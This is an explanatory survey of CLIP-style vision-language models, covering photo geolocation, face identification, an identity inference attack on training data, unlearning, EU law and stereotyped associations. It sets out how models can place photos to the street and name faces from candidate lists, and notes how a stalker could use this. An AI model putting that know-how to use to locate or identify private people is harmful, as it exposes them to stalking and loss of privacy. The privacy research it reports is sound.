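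*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, *EarthWhere*. It combines 500 multiple-choice questions about countries with 310 pictures that models must place much more precisely, often to the street. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best among 13 models, with an overall score of 56.32%. Web search helped with the precise questions but often not with the country questions, where it lowered GPT-4o's score by 13.2%. On the precise questions, models scored up to 42.7% higher on pictures from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili. Li, Yu and colleagues likewise found better results in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data.

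*LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared GeoCLIP directly with other systems on 300 photographs from China that people had managed to locate. GeoCLIP placed 16.33% within 25 km of the true location, and GPT-5 placed 40.33%. The team's own agent, which can search the web with text and images, placed 82% within 25 km and more than half within 1 km. Without image search, its share within 25 km fell to 43.67%. The photographs came from a public website, so image search may sometimes have found the same picture elsewhere. That would not work for a photograph that nobody had posted before.

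The best human players were still ahead in a test from November 2026. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr world championship, in which the models could turn the camera and move along the street. An estimate of the game's scoring rule is

$$S(d)=5000\,e^{-10d/D}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the guess and the right place and $D$ is about 14,917 km. A perfect guess gets 5,000 points, and a guess 207 km away gets about 4,352. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with an average of 4,352.4 points, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770.3, equivalent to a distance of about 70 km. These distances are conversions of the average scores, not average errors.

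The gap may already be smaller. When Mao and colleagues took away the ability to move, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4,646, perhaps because it no longer used its limited steps on walking. They also did not test any GPT-6 models. However, the players had only a minute per round, while the models had up to 40 steps but no map on which to place their guesses.

Many older comparisons between specialised and general models were misleading. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a system's score on the usual tests depends partly on how well it recognises the photographer. Pictures from one account often share a camera, style and region, so a system can locate a test picture by matching it to training pictures from the same account. In OpenStreetView-5M, a large set of street-level images, 98.24% of the test pictures came from accounts that also appeared in the training data.

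The team divided the data again so that no account appeared in both parts. The table shows how often four systems then named the right country for a sample of 5,000 pictures.

| System | Usual training data | No shared photographers |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK, a specialised system | 73.6% | 46.9% |
| Closest match by StreetCLIP embedding | 70.7% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | 57.9% |

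The general models used none of this training data, so their results didn't change. Removing the same number of training pictures at random had almost no effect on the specialised systems, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain their losses.

This also affects the earlier figures for GeoCLIP. Its training data came from a collection that includes work by the photographers who took 70.21% of the pictures in YFCC26k, so its accuracy on that set is probably higher than it would be on pictures by other photographers. On YFCC4k, a similar but smaller set, GeoCLIP located 9.59% of the pictures within 1 km, compared with 24.34% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

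### Location privacy

Phones often store GPS coordinates in a photograph's file. People who want to hide where they live can delete the coordinates before posting the picture, but the buildings, plants and signs in it can still reveal the location. *GeoCloak* (2026) gives the example of a shared photograph that a model placed in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, with an error of 0 km. After the researchers edited a single clue, the model placed it in Bucharest, 5,243 km away. This is one chosen example, but it shows that a small detail can be enough to give away a location.

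Locating a photograph used to take skill and patience. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes how reasoning models can now compare several possible locations and check them with a web search. A stalker could use such a model to find someone's home, workplace or regular running route from pictures the person thought were harmless.

Average accuracy can make the risk look smaller than it is, because a stalker may have many photographs of the same person and need to locate only one. If a model had a 10% chance of placing any one picture within 1 km, and the chances were independent, the probability of it placing at least one of 20 pictures that accurately would be $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. In practice the chances would not be independent, and the stalker would still have to work out which guess was right, for example by looking for several guesses that agree.

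For pictures from OpenStreetView-5M whose photographer was also in the reference collection, the closest match by StreetCLIP embedding came from that photographer 57.9% of the time. Because of this photographer effect, people who have posted pictures with their locations may have made their later pictures easier to locate, even if they delete the coordinates from the new ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, for people with no pictures in such a collection, the usual rankings understate the danger from general models, which anyone can use without building a collection first.

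## Recognition of faces and its consequences for privacy

CLIP can often name the person in a photograph, although OpenAI did not build it to recognise faces. Captions of news and publicity pictures usually include the subject's name, so training brings the embeddings of the face and the name close together. CLIP can then identify people through zero-shot classification, with names as the candidate labels, even when no single neuron responds specifically to that person.

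To identify a face with CLIP, the user has to supply possible names, and CLIP matches the face to one of them even if the right name is missing. The method therefore suits someone who already has a list of candidates, such as the staff of a company or the guests at a party.

### The celebrity tests

OpenAI measured CLIP's ability to recognize faces in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, using about 8,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. The table shows how often CLIP chose the right name.

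| Model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| RN50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| RN50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Guessing | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Expanding the list from 1,000 to 2,000 names lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Radford and colleagues found the results noteworthy because CLIP had learned the names from ordinary web captions, without a data set made for the purpose. They did not consider the results competitive with commercial products such as Google's Celebrity Recognition. They also predicted that more powerful models would need fewer pictures of a person to connect the face with the name.

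### Dedicated face recognition

A dedicated face recognition model learns only from pictures of faces labelled by identity. It produces similar embeddings for two photographs of the same person, so it identifies people by comparing a new photograph with reference photographs. CLIP compares the new photograph with people's names instead, so it doesn't need reference photographs.

Both kinds of model can judge whether two photographs show the same person. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) set each model's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of different people, then measured the share of same-person pairs it matched. The test sets were Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and a larger collection with 50,000 people.

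| Model | LFW, tightly cropped faces | LFW, wider pictures | 50,000 people, cropped faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 63.5% | 70.7% | 30.9% |
| AdaFace, a dedicated model | 99.1% | 77.3% | 99.3% |

CLIP did better when the picture included hair, shoulders and background, whereas AdaFace, which was trained on tight crops, did worse. Because CLIP benefits from this context, combining the two models' scores can help. On one difficult set, at a threshold of one false match in a million, the combination raised the share of genuine pairs matched from 72.6% for AdaFace alone to 80.1%. On another set, it lowered the share from 87.4% to 66.1%.

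### The Identity Inference Attack

If CLIP can name someone, it was probably trained on captioned pictures of them. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in the Identity Inference Attack (IDIA), which tests whether a person's pictures were in a model's training data. The tester needs several photographs of the person, their name and access to the model's outputs, but not to its weights or training data.

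The tester adds the real name to a list $Z$ of other names and writes several caption templates, such as "a photo of X". For photograph $x_m$ and template $p_n$, the model's choice is the name whose caption is most similar to the photograph:

$$\hat z_{m,n}=\underset{z\in Z}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}\big(x_m,\;p_n(z)\big)$$

For each template, the tester takes the name that CLIP chose for the most photographs. The score $S$ is the number of templates for which that name is the person's real name. If $S$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues used up to 30 photographs, 21 templates and 1,000 names made by combining common American first names and surnames. They set $\tau$ to 1, so one template with the right name was enough.

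Here is a small example with an invented person, Nora Lind, five photographs and three templates:

| Template | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of X" | Nora Lind | Mary Hill | Nora Lind | Nora Lind | Ruth Cole | Nora Lind |
| "X at a gala" | Mary Hill | Mary Hill | Nora Lind | Ruth Cole | Mary Hill | Mary Hill |
| "a person named X" | Ruth Cole | Mary Hill | Nora Lind | Ruth Cole | Ruth Cole | Ruth Cole |

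The real name wins for one template, so $S=1$ and the result is positive, even though CLIP chose it in only 5 of 15 cases. With $\tau=2$ the result would be negative.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that a false positive is very unlikely, because a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and would have to be right for most of the photographs. This assumes that the guesses are independent, but photographs of one person look alike, so a model that has never seen the person might choose "Mary Hill" for all 30. In the worst case, the model chooses the same arbitrary name for every photograph with a given template, and that name is correct for one template in 1,000. With 21 templates, about 2% of people outside the training data could then test positive.

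A positive result is good evidence that the model learned to connect this face with this name, and therefore that its training data contained captioned pictures of the person. It does not show which pictures were used or whether anyone gave permission to use them.

### Controlling for fame

Testing the attack only on film stars would be misleading. A star may appear in thousands of captioned pictures, so success with stars would be weak evidence that the attack works on someone who appears in ten. CLIP might also recognise a star from a costume or a film set instead of the face. Almost every star is in any large web collection, so there would be few absent stars on whom to measure false positives.

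Hintersdorf and colleagues had trouble finding people who were absent from LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned pictures. The captions named all 507 actors for whom they had enough photographs. They therefore considered 18 European celebrities who were less likely to appear on English-language websites, eight of whom the captions never named. They excluded anyone who appeared 300 times or more, which left 144 people in the data and eight outside it.

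For a stricter test, the researchers trained their own models on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose creators had replaced names with general words such as "actor". They used face recognition to choose 200 celebrities who seemed to be rare or absent in the images, then added captioned photographs of 100 of them and left out the other 100. Since both groups were famous, fame alone could not explain a difference between them. The researchers trained 18 models, one for each combination of three image encoders and six numbers of photographs per added person (1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75).

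The table gives the results with 30 photographs per person. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the data whom the attack detected, and the false-positive rate is the share of people not in the data whom it wrongly flagged.

| Training data | Image encoders | Pictures per person | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 | Fewer than 300 | Above 69% | 0% |
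| CC3M with added people | ResNet-50, RN50x4, ViT-B/32 | 75 | Above 95% | Below 1.8% |

The 0% false-positive rate is weak evidence because it comes from only eight people. Even if the true rate were 31%, a test of eight people would produce no false positives 5% of the time. The CC3M figure is more reliable because it comes from 100 people, and it is close to the worst case of 2%.

Among models trained on LAION-400M, the attack's true-positive rate was 11.75 percentage points higher for ViT-L/14 than for the smaller ViT-B/32. Model size made no noticeable difference on CC3M. On both datasets, the attack detected more people when the training data contained more pictures of each person. With ten pictures per person in CC3M, it detected about two people in three. With a single picture, it detected 24.9% for the ViT-B/32 model. For the ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-400M, 25 to 50 pictures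 among 400 million were enough to detect about three people in five. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that someone was left out of the training data, especially if few pictures of them exist online.

### Auditing a model and exposing a person

The attack could help people find out whether a company used their pictures without permission. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the data that a company processes about them. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that a developer would search hundreds of millions of pictures to answer such a request. They suggest that people could run the attack themselves and use a positive result as evidence in court.

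The strength of that evidence depends on what share of the people who run the test are in the training data. Suppose that 10,000 people test themselves and that 100 of them each appear in the data once. At the rates above, the attack would detect about 25 of the 100 and wrongly flag up to 178 of the other 9,900. With 178 false positives, only about one positive result in eight would be correct. A higher threshold $\tau$ would reduce the false positives but would also miss more people who are in the data.

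The same procedure can harm the people it tests. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, finding out that someone was in the data would reveal their diagnosis. The attack starts with a known name, but Hintersdorf and colleagues think a similar method could identify a stranger. It would try many first names and surnames and count how often CLIP predicts each one. Knowing the person's name would also make it more serious if other information leaked, such as where the photograph was taken.

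Developers could remove names from captions before training, as in CC3M. The model might still connect a face with a job, a home town or a username, and a tester could use those instead of names.

An audit has its own privacy problem, since the tester has to give the model photographs of the person. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, avoid this by using only the name. Like feature visualization, their method, UMID, adjusts an image, but the goal is to bring the image's embedding as close as possible to the name's rather than to activate a neuron. UMID repeats this from 100 different starting points. If the model learned the name together with a face, the matches should be closer and more consistent than those for random gibberish. The method requires access to the model's weights.

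For a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on one picture per person, UMID correctly classified 91.7% of people, compared with 68.4% for the Identity Inference Attack. For a ViT-B/32, their accuracy was almost equal (68.4% and 67.7%). The comparison favours UMID because Cheng and colleagues gave the older attack only three photographs per person. Their precision and recall figures for the older attack on the ResNet-50 imply a false-positive rate of about 18%, ten times higher than Hintersdorf and colleagues found with 30 photographs per person.

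Cheng and colleagues trained their own models because they consider audits of public ones unreliable. Nobody has a full index of the people in the public models' training sets, so auditors cannot check the answers.

### Identification by newer models

Many models that answer questions about pictures now include CLIP-style image encoders. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested whether 27 such open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right for 93.3% of pairs in the LFW dataset, compared with 99.8% for a dedicated face-recognition model and 50% for guessing. For photographs taken 30 years apart, its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 98.3% for the dedicated model. Its accuracy also varied by ethnic group, from 60.4% for pairs labelled African to 76.7% for pairs labelled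 Caucasian, while the dedicated model scored above 97% for every group.

More photographs of a person seem to help these models, as they help the Identity Inference Attack. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), every model that gave usable results did better on a test that averaged its scores over several pictures of each person.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left commercial models out of their comparison because of licence terms. Such models can also be hard to assess because some give evasive answers when asked who is in a picture. *MMPB* (2025) describes GPT-4o answering "Unknown" when asked whether a particular person was in a picture, even after it had been given a labelled photograph of them. Such an answer doesn't show that the model is unable to recognise the person.

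A model that names the person in a photograph correctly may not have recognised the face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced a public figure's face in well-known photographs with a synthetic one. When asked who was in the picture, some models still named the missing person in up to 72.7% of their answers. Kimi-K3 did so in 62.1%. When it could tell that the new face, shown alone, was not the named person, it still judged the whole photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. The familiar scene was evidently enough to produce the name. This supports the worry about testing identification on celebrities, although Bao and colleagues did not test CLIP.

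People who aren't famous face a different risk, that a model will piece together details about them from several sources. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on synthetic profiles that linked faces and names to private information. They report that 60% of widely used models could make such connections, with up to 80% accuracy. The people were invented, so the models could not have memorized details about them during training.

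### Removing a person from CLIP

Someone who finds that a model has learned their face may want the developer to remove it. Retraining without their pictures would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the finished model. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change just one layer. They collect 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of the person and define a loss that falls as the pictures' embeddings $v_i$ move away from those of their captions, $t_i$. Written so that lower is better, it is

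$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(v_i,t_i)$$

The method, called SLUG, calculates the gradient of this loss once. It then looks for a layer $l$ where the gradient is large relative to the layer's weights $\theta_l$, and nearly at right angles to the gradient of CLIP's usual loss on other pictures. A small step in such a direction weakens the link between the person and the name but hardly changes the usual loss. The new weights are

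$$\theta_l^{*}=\theta_l-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{forget}}$$

and a search over step sizes $\lambda$ finds one that removes the person with little damage elsewhere. The table compares SLUG with two other methods, in tests on five people.

| Model | Accuracy on the removed person | Accuracy on celebrities in CelebA | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP model | 73.1% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
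| SLUG | 0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Repeated small steps across the whole model | 0% | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 36.0% | 51.8% |

SLUG hardly changed ImageNet accuracy, but it made the model about three points worse at naming celebrities. Removing one person from a model can also affect others who look similar. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) addresses this problem in image generators, using test pairs such as Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

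Editing CLIP also affects models built on it. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, uses a CLIP image encoder. Cai and colleagues removed ten celebrities from the encoder, one at a time. On average, LLaVA then named the removed celebrity in 2.8% of pictures, down from 99.5%. Its average score on a test of visual perception also fell, from 1,481 to 1,296.

Cai and colleagues do not claim that their method erases people completely, and they warn that an attacker with access to the weights might recover the information. In their experiments, the method also needed at least a thousand pictures, and few private individuals would have that many online.

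*Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), which studies dedicated face recognition models, distinguishes two goals often called "forgetting". The first is to produce a model equivalent to one trained without the person's data, and the second is to produce a model that can no longer recognise the person. SLUG's tests measure only the second. A developer who used SLUG could therefore make the Identity Inference Attack return a negative result even though the model had been trained on the person's pictures.

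Another option is to limit what CLIP memorises. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports doing this without the loss of performance that an earlier method caused, but it measures memorisation in general, not only of people.

### The law on scraped face pictures

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face pictures from the internet or security cameras. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the limits of this ban. "Untargeted" means gathering as much as possible without focusing on particular people, so the ban doesn't cover collecting pictures of specific individuals. It also doesn't cover scraping without AI tools or collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, and it doesn't seem to stop the police from using databases that already existed.

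It is unclear whether the ban could cover a model like CLIP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a database counts as a face recognition database if it can be used for that purpose, even if it also has others. But the guidelines define a database as a collection organised for rapid search, which doesn't describe a model's weights well. A searchable index of the training pictures would fit the definition better. Hintersdorf and colleagues used such an index to look for celebrities in CC3M.

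The GDPR treats face pictures as personal data and gives them stricter protection when someone processes them to identify a particular person. Under the European Commission's guidelines, posting a picture on social media doesn't count as consent to its use in a face recognition database.

Regulators have applied these rules to Clearview AI, a company that scraped billions of pictures of faces for a search service. Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. The breaches included processing data without a legal basis and failing to respect people's rights to see and erase their data. Clearview sells face identification, so these decisions don't settle how the rules apply to a general model that incidentally learned to recognize some faces.

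Hintersdorf and colleagues recount that the photo storage company Everalbum trained face recognition models on its users' photographs without their specific consent. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete the models and algorithms as well as the photographs.

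## Stereotyped and offensive associations

CLIP learned some of the prejudices in web captions because its training rewards any association that helps match an image with its caption. These prejudices appear in single neurons, in the weights that captions give to those neurons, and in the final embeddings. It is harder to establish whether they change what CLIP does for a user.

### Terrorism, Islam and immigration

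Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another neuron links illegal immigration with Latin American countries. OpenAI lists neurons 1895 and 395, which are probably the same two, and neuron 1257, which responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The company compares neuron 1257 with earlier photo-tagging incidents involving other models.

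A single neuron can respond to two things by accident, so Goh and colleagues also checked the layer as a whole. They compared image-based word embeddings after subtracting the average embedding of 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror". The two words look quite different, so spelling can't explain the similarity.

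Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because all rendered words are black letters on a white background.

The association probably comes from news coverage that mentions the two subjects together. A feature that tracks topics would respond to a headline about Muslims condemning an attack much as it would to one accusing them of an attack.

Some of CLIP's formulas for emotion words also rely on such associations. "Accepted" draws on an LGBT neuron, "confident" on a neuron for overweight people and "pressured" on one for Asian culture. The caption "i am feeling confident" gives the overweight neuron a positive weight, so a picture of an overweight person scores higher for that caption whatever their expression, even though a person's weight is not evidence of how they feel. The link isn't insulting and may come from body-positive posts, although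 nobody has traced it.

### Faces labelled as criminals and animals

OpenAI tested CLIP's output for offensive labels in 2021. The original CLIP paper and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) report the results. OpenAI gave the ViT-L/14 model 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces labeled by race, gender and age. The model had to choose one of 21 labels for each face. Fourteen combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

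| Group | Given a crime-related label | Given a non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the faces, and to Black people about twice as often as to any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. People under 20 had the highest rates of any age group, with about 18% given crime-related labels and 14% labelled as animals.

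The high rate at which CLIP gave white people crime-related labels is surprising, given other tests of the model. It may result from making the labels compete. People rarely write "white man" under a photograph of one, so that label may match weakly and a wrong one may score higher. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite evidence in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* that CLIP connects white faces with the label "white" less strongly than it connects other faces with their labels.

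Suppose a white man's photograph has a similarity of 0.20 with "white man" and 0.21 with "criminal", while a Black man's has 0.25 with "Black man" and 0.23 with "criminal". CLIP would label only the white man a criminal, even though the Black man's photograph is more similar to "criminal". The table therefore shows how often each group received an offensive label in this test, not how strongly CLIP associates the group with crime.

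Agarwal and colleagues then added one more label, "child", and repeated the test. The share of people aged 10 to 19 who were given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. In the original CLIP paper, the share for ages 3 to 9 fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. The share hardly changed for people in their thirties (13.9% to 13.4%). Only the set of labels had changed, so many of the errors with children came from the lack of a suitable label.

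These results come from one early model and a list of labels that the researchers designed to provoke offensive errors. They are still a useful warning to developers, because anyone can give CLIP a new list of labels, and it will always choose one of them.

### Scoring an association

Researchers can avoid the competition between labels by measuring how close one caption is to different groups of faces. Let $c$ be the embedding of a caption, $G$ the image embeddings for one group and $D$ those for everyone in the collection. The score is

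$$d(c,G)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in G}\cos(c,x)-\text{mean}_{x\in D\setminus G}\cos(c,x)}{\text{std}_{x\in D}\cos(c,x)}$$

The numerator is the group's average similarity to the caption minus the average for everyone else. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the similarity varies from face to face. The division is needed because CLIP's similarities span a narrow range. For example, the gap between averages of 0.23 and 0.21 would look trivial, but with a standard deviation of 0.02 the score would be 1, meaning the gap is as large as the typical variation among faces.

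Hamidieh and colleagues applied this score to So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), a list of 374 words covering ten types of bias, including crime, health, occupation and religion. They chose the words from earlier studies and suggestions by GPT-3.5, and acknowledge that the list has a Western slant. They put each word into a caption such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person" and compared each caption with the FairFace pictures. They also looked at who appeared in the 100 closest pictures.

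In OpenCLIP, the crime-related word most closely associated with Middle Eastern people was "terrorist", with a score of 1.05. The top words for other groups had much lower scores, such as "abnormal" for East Asian people (0.40), "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for white people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). The scores matter more than which words rank first, because some word in a list of insults will rank first for every group. A score of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype.

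Among words describing behaviour, "ambitious" was the most strongly associated with men and "bossy" with women. Some associations appeared only when race and gender were considered together. More than half of the pictures closest to "homemaker" showed Indian women, who would make up about 7% if all 14 combinations of race and gender appeared equally often.

The team compared four models. Occupations produced the largest gender imbalances, while religion, politics and education produced the largest racial ones. OpenCLIP was the least biased of the four by race but the most biased by gender, so a single ranking of the models by overall bias would be misleading.

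### How much the training data explains

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but researchers can examine the LAION datasets used to train open versions. Hamidieh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions containing both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69.0% of captions with "nurse" and male in 74.2% of those with "CEO". This method misses the many examples in which only the picture indicates the person's gender.

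In October 2025, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues filled this gap in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* by labelling the pictures themselves. Some of the original links no longer worked, which left about 376 million image–caption pairs. Software drew boxes around 277 million people, and the team dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high. Classifiers then assigned a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity to each of the remaining 200 million people, or marked them as unclear. Another model wrote a description of each person.

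Two people checked a sample of 648 pictures. They never disagreed with the classifier about whether someone was male or female, though they sometimes thought the picture didn't show it clearly. Agreement about race was lower. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the classifier's average agreement with the two people was 0.638, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier was thus about as consistent as a person on a judgement where people often differ.

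About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% contained women. About 28% contained white people, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and more than half had no clear race label.

The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share when the caption contains a crime word |
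|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people were therefore about three times as common in these pictures as in the collection overall. This figure could be too high if the classifier labeled people as Middle Eastern based on clues such as weapons or desert scenery. Girrbach and colleagues noticed it inferring gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

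To find out how far such patterns carry over to models, the team took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and calculated the share of pictures showing women, leaving out pictures with both men and women. They then used a version of the score above to measure whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. The correlation between the share in the data and the model's score was 0.75, 0.80 or 0.84, depending on which pictures they used to represent men and women. A linear fit from the data to the model explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

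The team summarises this as 60–70% of gender bias, but the percentage measures how well the data predict differences between words, such as "nurse" leaning further towards women than "farmer" does. It would stay the same if the model also moved every word towards men by the same amount. The result also doesn't show that balanced data would remove 60–70% of the bias, since nobody retrained the models on balanced data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white.

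*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also links bias to the training data. Across 131 CLIP models, the choice of data set and filtering method predicted bias better than the model's size or design did. Filtering may also pass bias from one model to the next. LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep, so stereotyped pairs may have had a better chance of being kept.

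### From association to harm

A neuron for a sensitive subject can be useful. A model that helps moderators find terrorist propaganda has to represent terrorism, but CLIP's terrorism neuron is a problem because it responds to a religion as well. CLIP also has a "toxic" neuron for hate speech and sexual content, which Goh and colleagues suggest might help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. They treat sensitive neurons as warning signs, especially of biases that few people would think to test for. For example, one neuron responds to children's drawings and to words such as "mom" and "dad", so CLIP might treat someone differently because of a drawing on the wall behind them.

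Some associations inside the network never reach the output. For example, the ReLU removes the Donald Trump neuron's negative responses. Other associations change the labels' scores but not which label ranks first. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they counted only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the most likely labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Users of an application that showed only the top label would not see these associations, even though they would appear if it stored every plausible tag.

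A high threshold isn't a reliable safeguard, though. Given a different list of labels, taken from those three commercial services had returned for the same photographs, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and "blonde" more often to women, even at a threshold of 4%.

Image search is especially sensitive to small associations because it returns only the best matches from a large collection. If two equal-sized groups of images had similarities to a caption that followed bell curves with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, the curves would mostly overlap, but the group with the higher average would supply nearly three-quarters of the top 0.1% of results.

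In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how closely search results follow the associations in the embeddings. In one experiment, they took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men, and scored how much closer each portrait was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 closest sentences from about 20,000 of the form "This is the word happy" and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words. Across 114 analyses with two CLIP models and a related model, BLIP-2, the average correlation between the associations and the search results was 0.83.

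Some correlation is to be expected, since both measurements use the same embeddings and the same kind of similarity. Of the 114 analyses, 42 were baselines that tested something other than bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The study is still good evidence that nothing in a plain search corrects the associations. It's weaker evidence of harm, because few real applications retrieve isolated adjectives for a portrait. Ghate and colleagues also say that their design doesn't fully establish cause and effect.

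The connection is less clear when developers build a larger system on top of CLIP. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias to the same language model. They trained only the small network between each CLIP model and the language model, so that the combined system could write captions and answer questions. They found no statistically significant correlation between the bias of the original CLIP model and that of the finished system in any of 28 comparisons.

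Ramos and colleagues think this is because the systems became more alike during training. The average similarity between the ten models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994, presumably because each had to adapt to the same language model. They conclude that the original bias is largely irrelevant to the finished system.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With only ten models, even the highest correlation, 0.61, was not statistically significant by the usual threshold, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The study also compared CLIP models with one another. If all ten shared a stereotype and passed it on equally to the finished systems, the correlation would be zero even though every system was biased.

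Editing the encoder of a finished system tests the connection more directly. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) switched off gender-related features in LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder, and asked the model yes-or-no questions about pictures of people. The share of "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women for 62% of the questions before the change and 50% after it. The encoder evidently has some influence on the bias of the larger system, although most of the differences remained.

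### What debiasing achieves

Studies of debiasing usually measure a model's bias by its MaxSkew. Researchers search a collection of faces with a neutral caption, such as one that names an occupation, and compare each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its expected share. MaxSkew is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio of actual to expected share. It is 0 if every group has its expected share. If men make up 70% of the results and their expected share is 50%, it is $\ln(0.7/0.5)\approx0.34$.

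The measure is better suited to a search for "doctor" than to one for "terrorist", where a model could get a perfect score by returning innocent people from every group in equal numbers.

Removing bias from CLIP is difficult partly because the model has two encoders. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found different biases in each. The image encoder associated men with careers and women with family, while the text encoder's clearest biases concerned race, and gender in relation to science. Correcting only one encoder leaves the other's biases in place. It can also make pictures and captions match less well, because their embeddings no longer change in the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small extra module that removes the bias from both sets of embeddings together.

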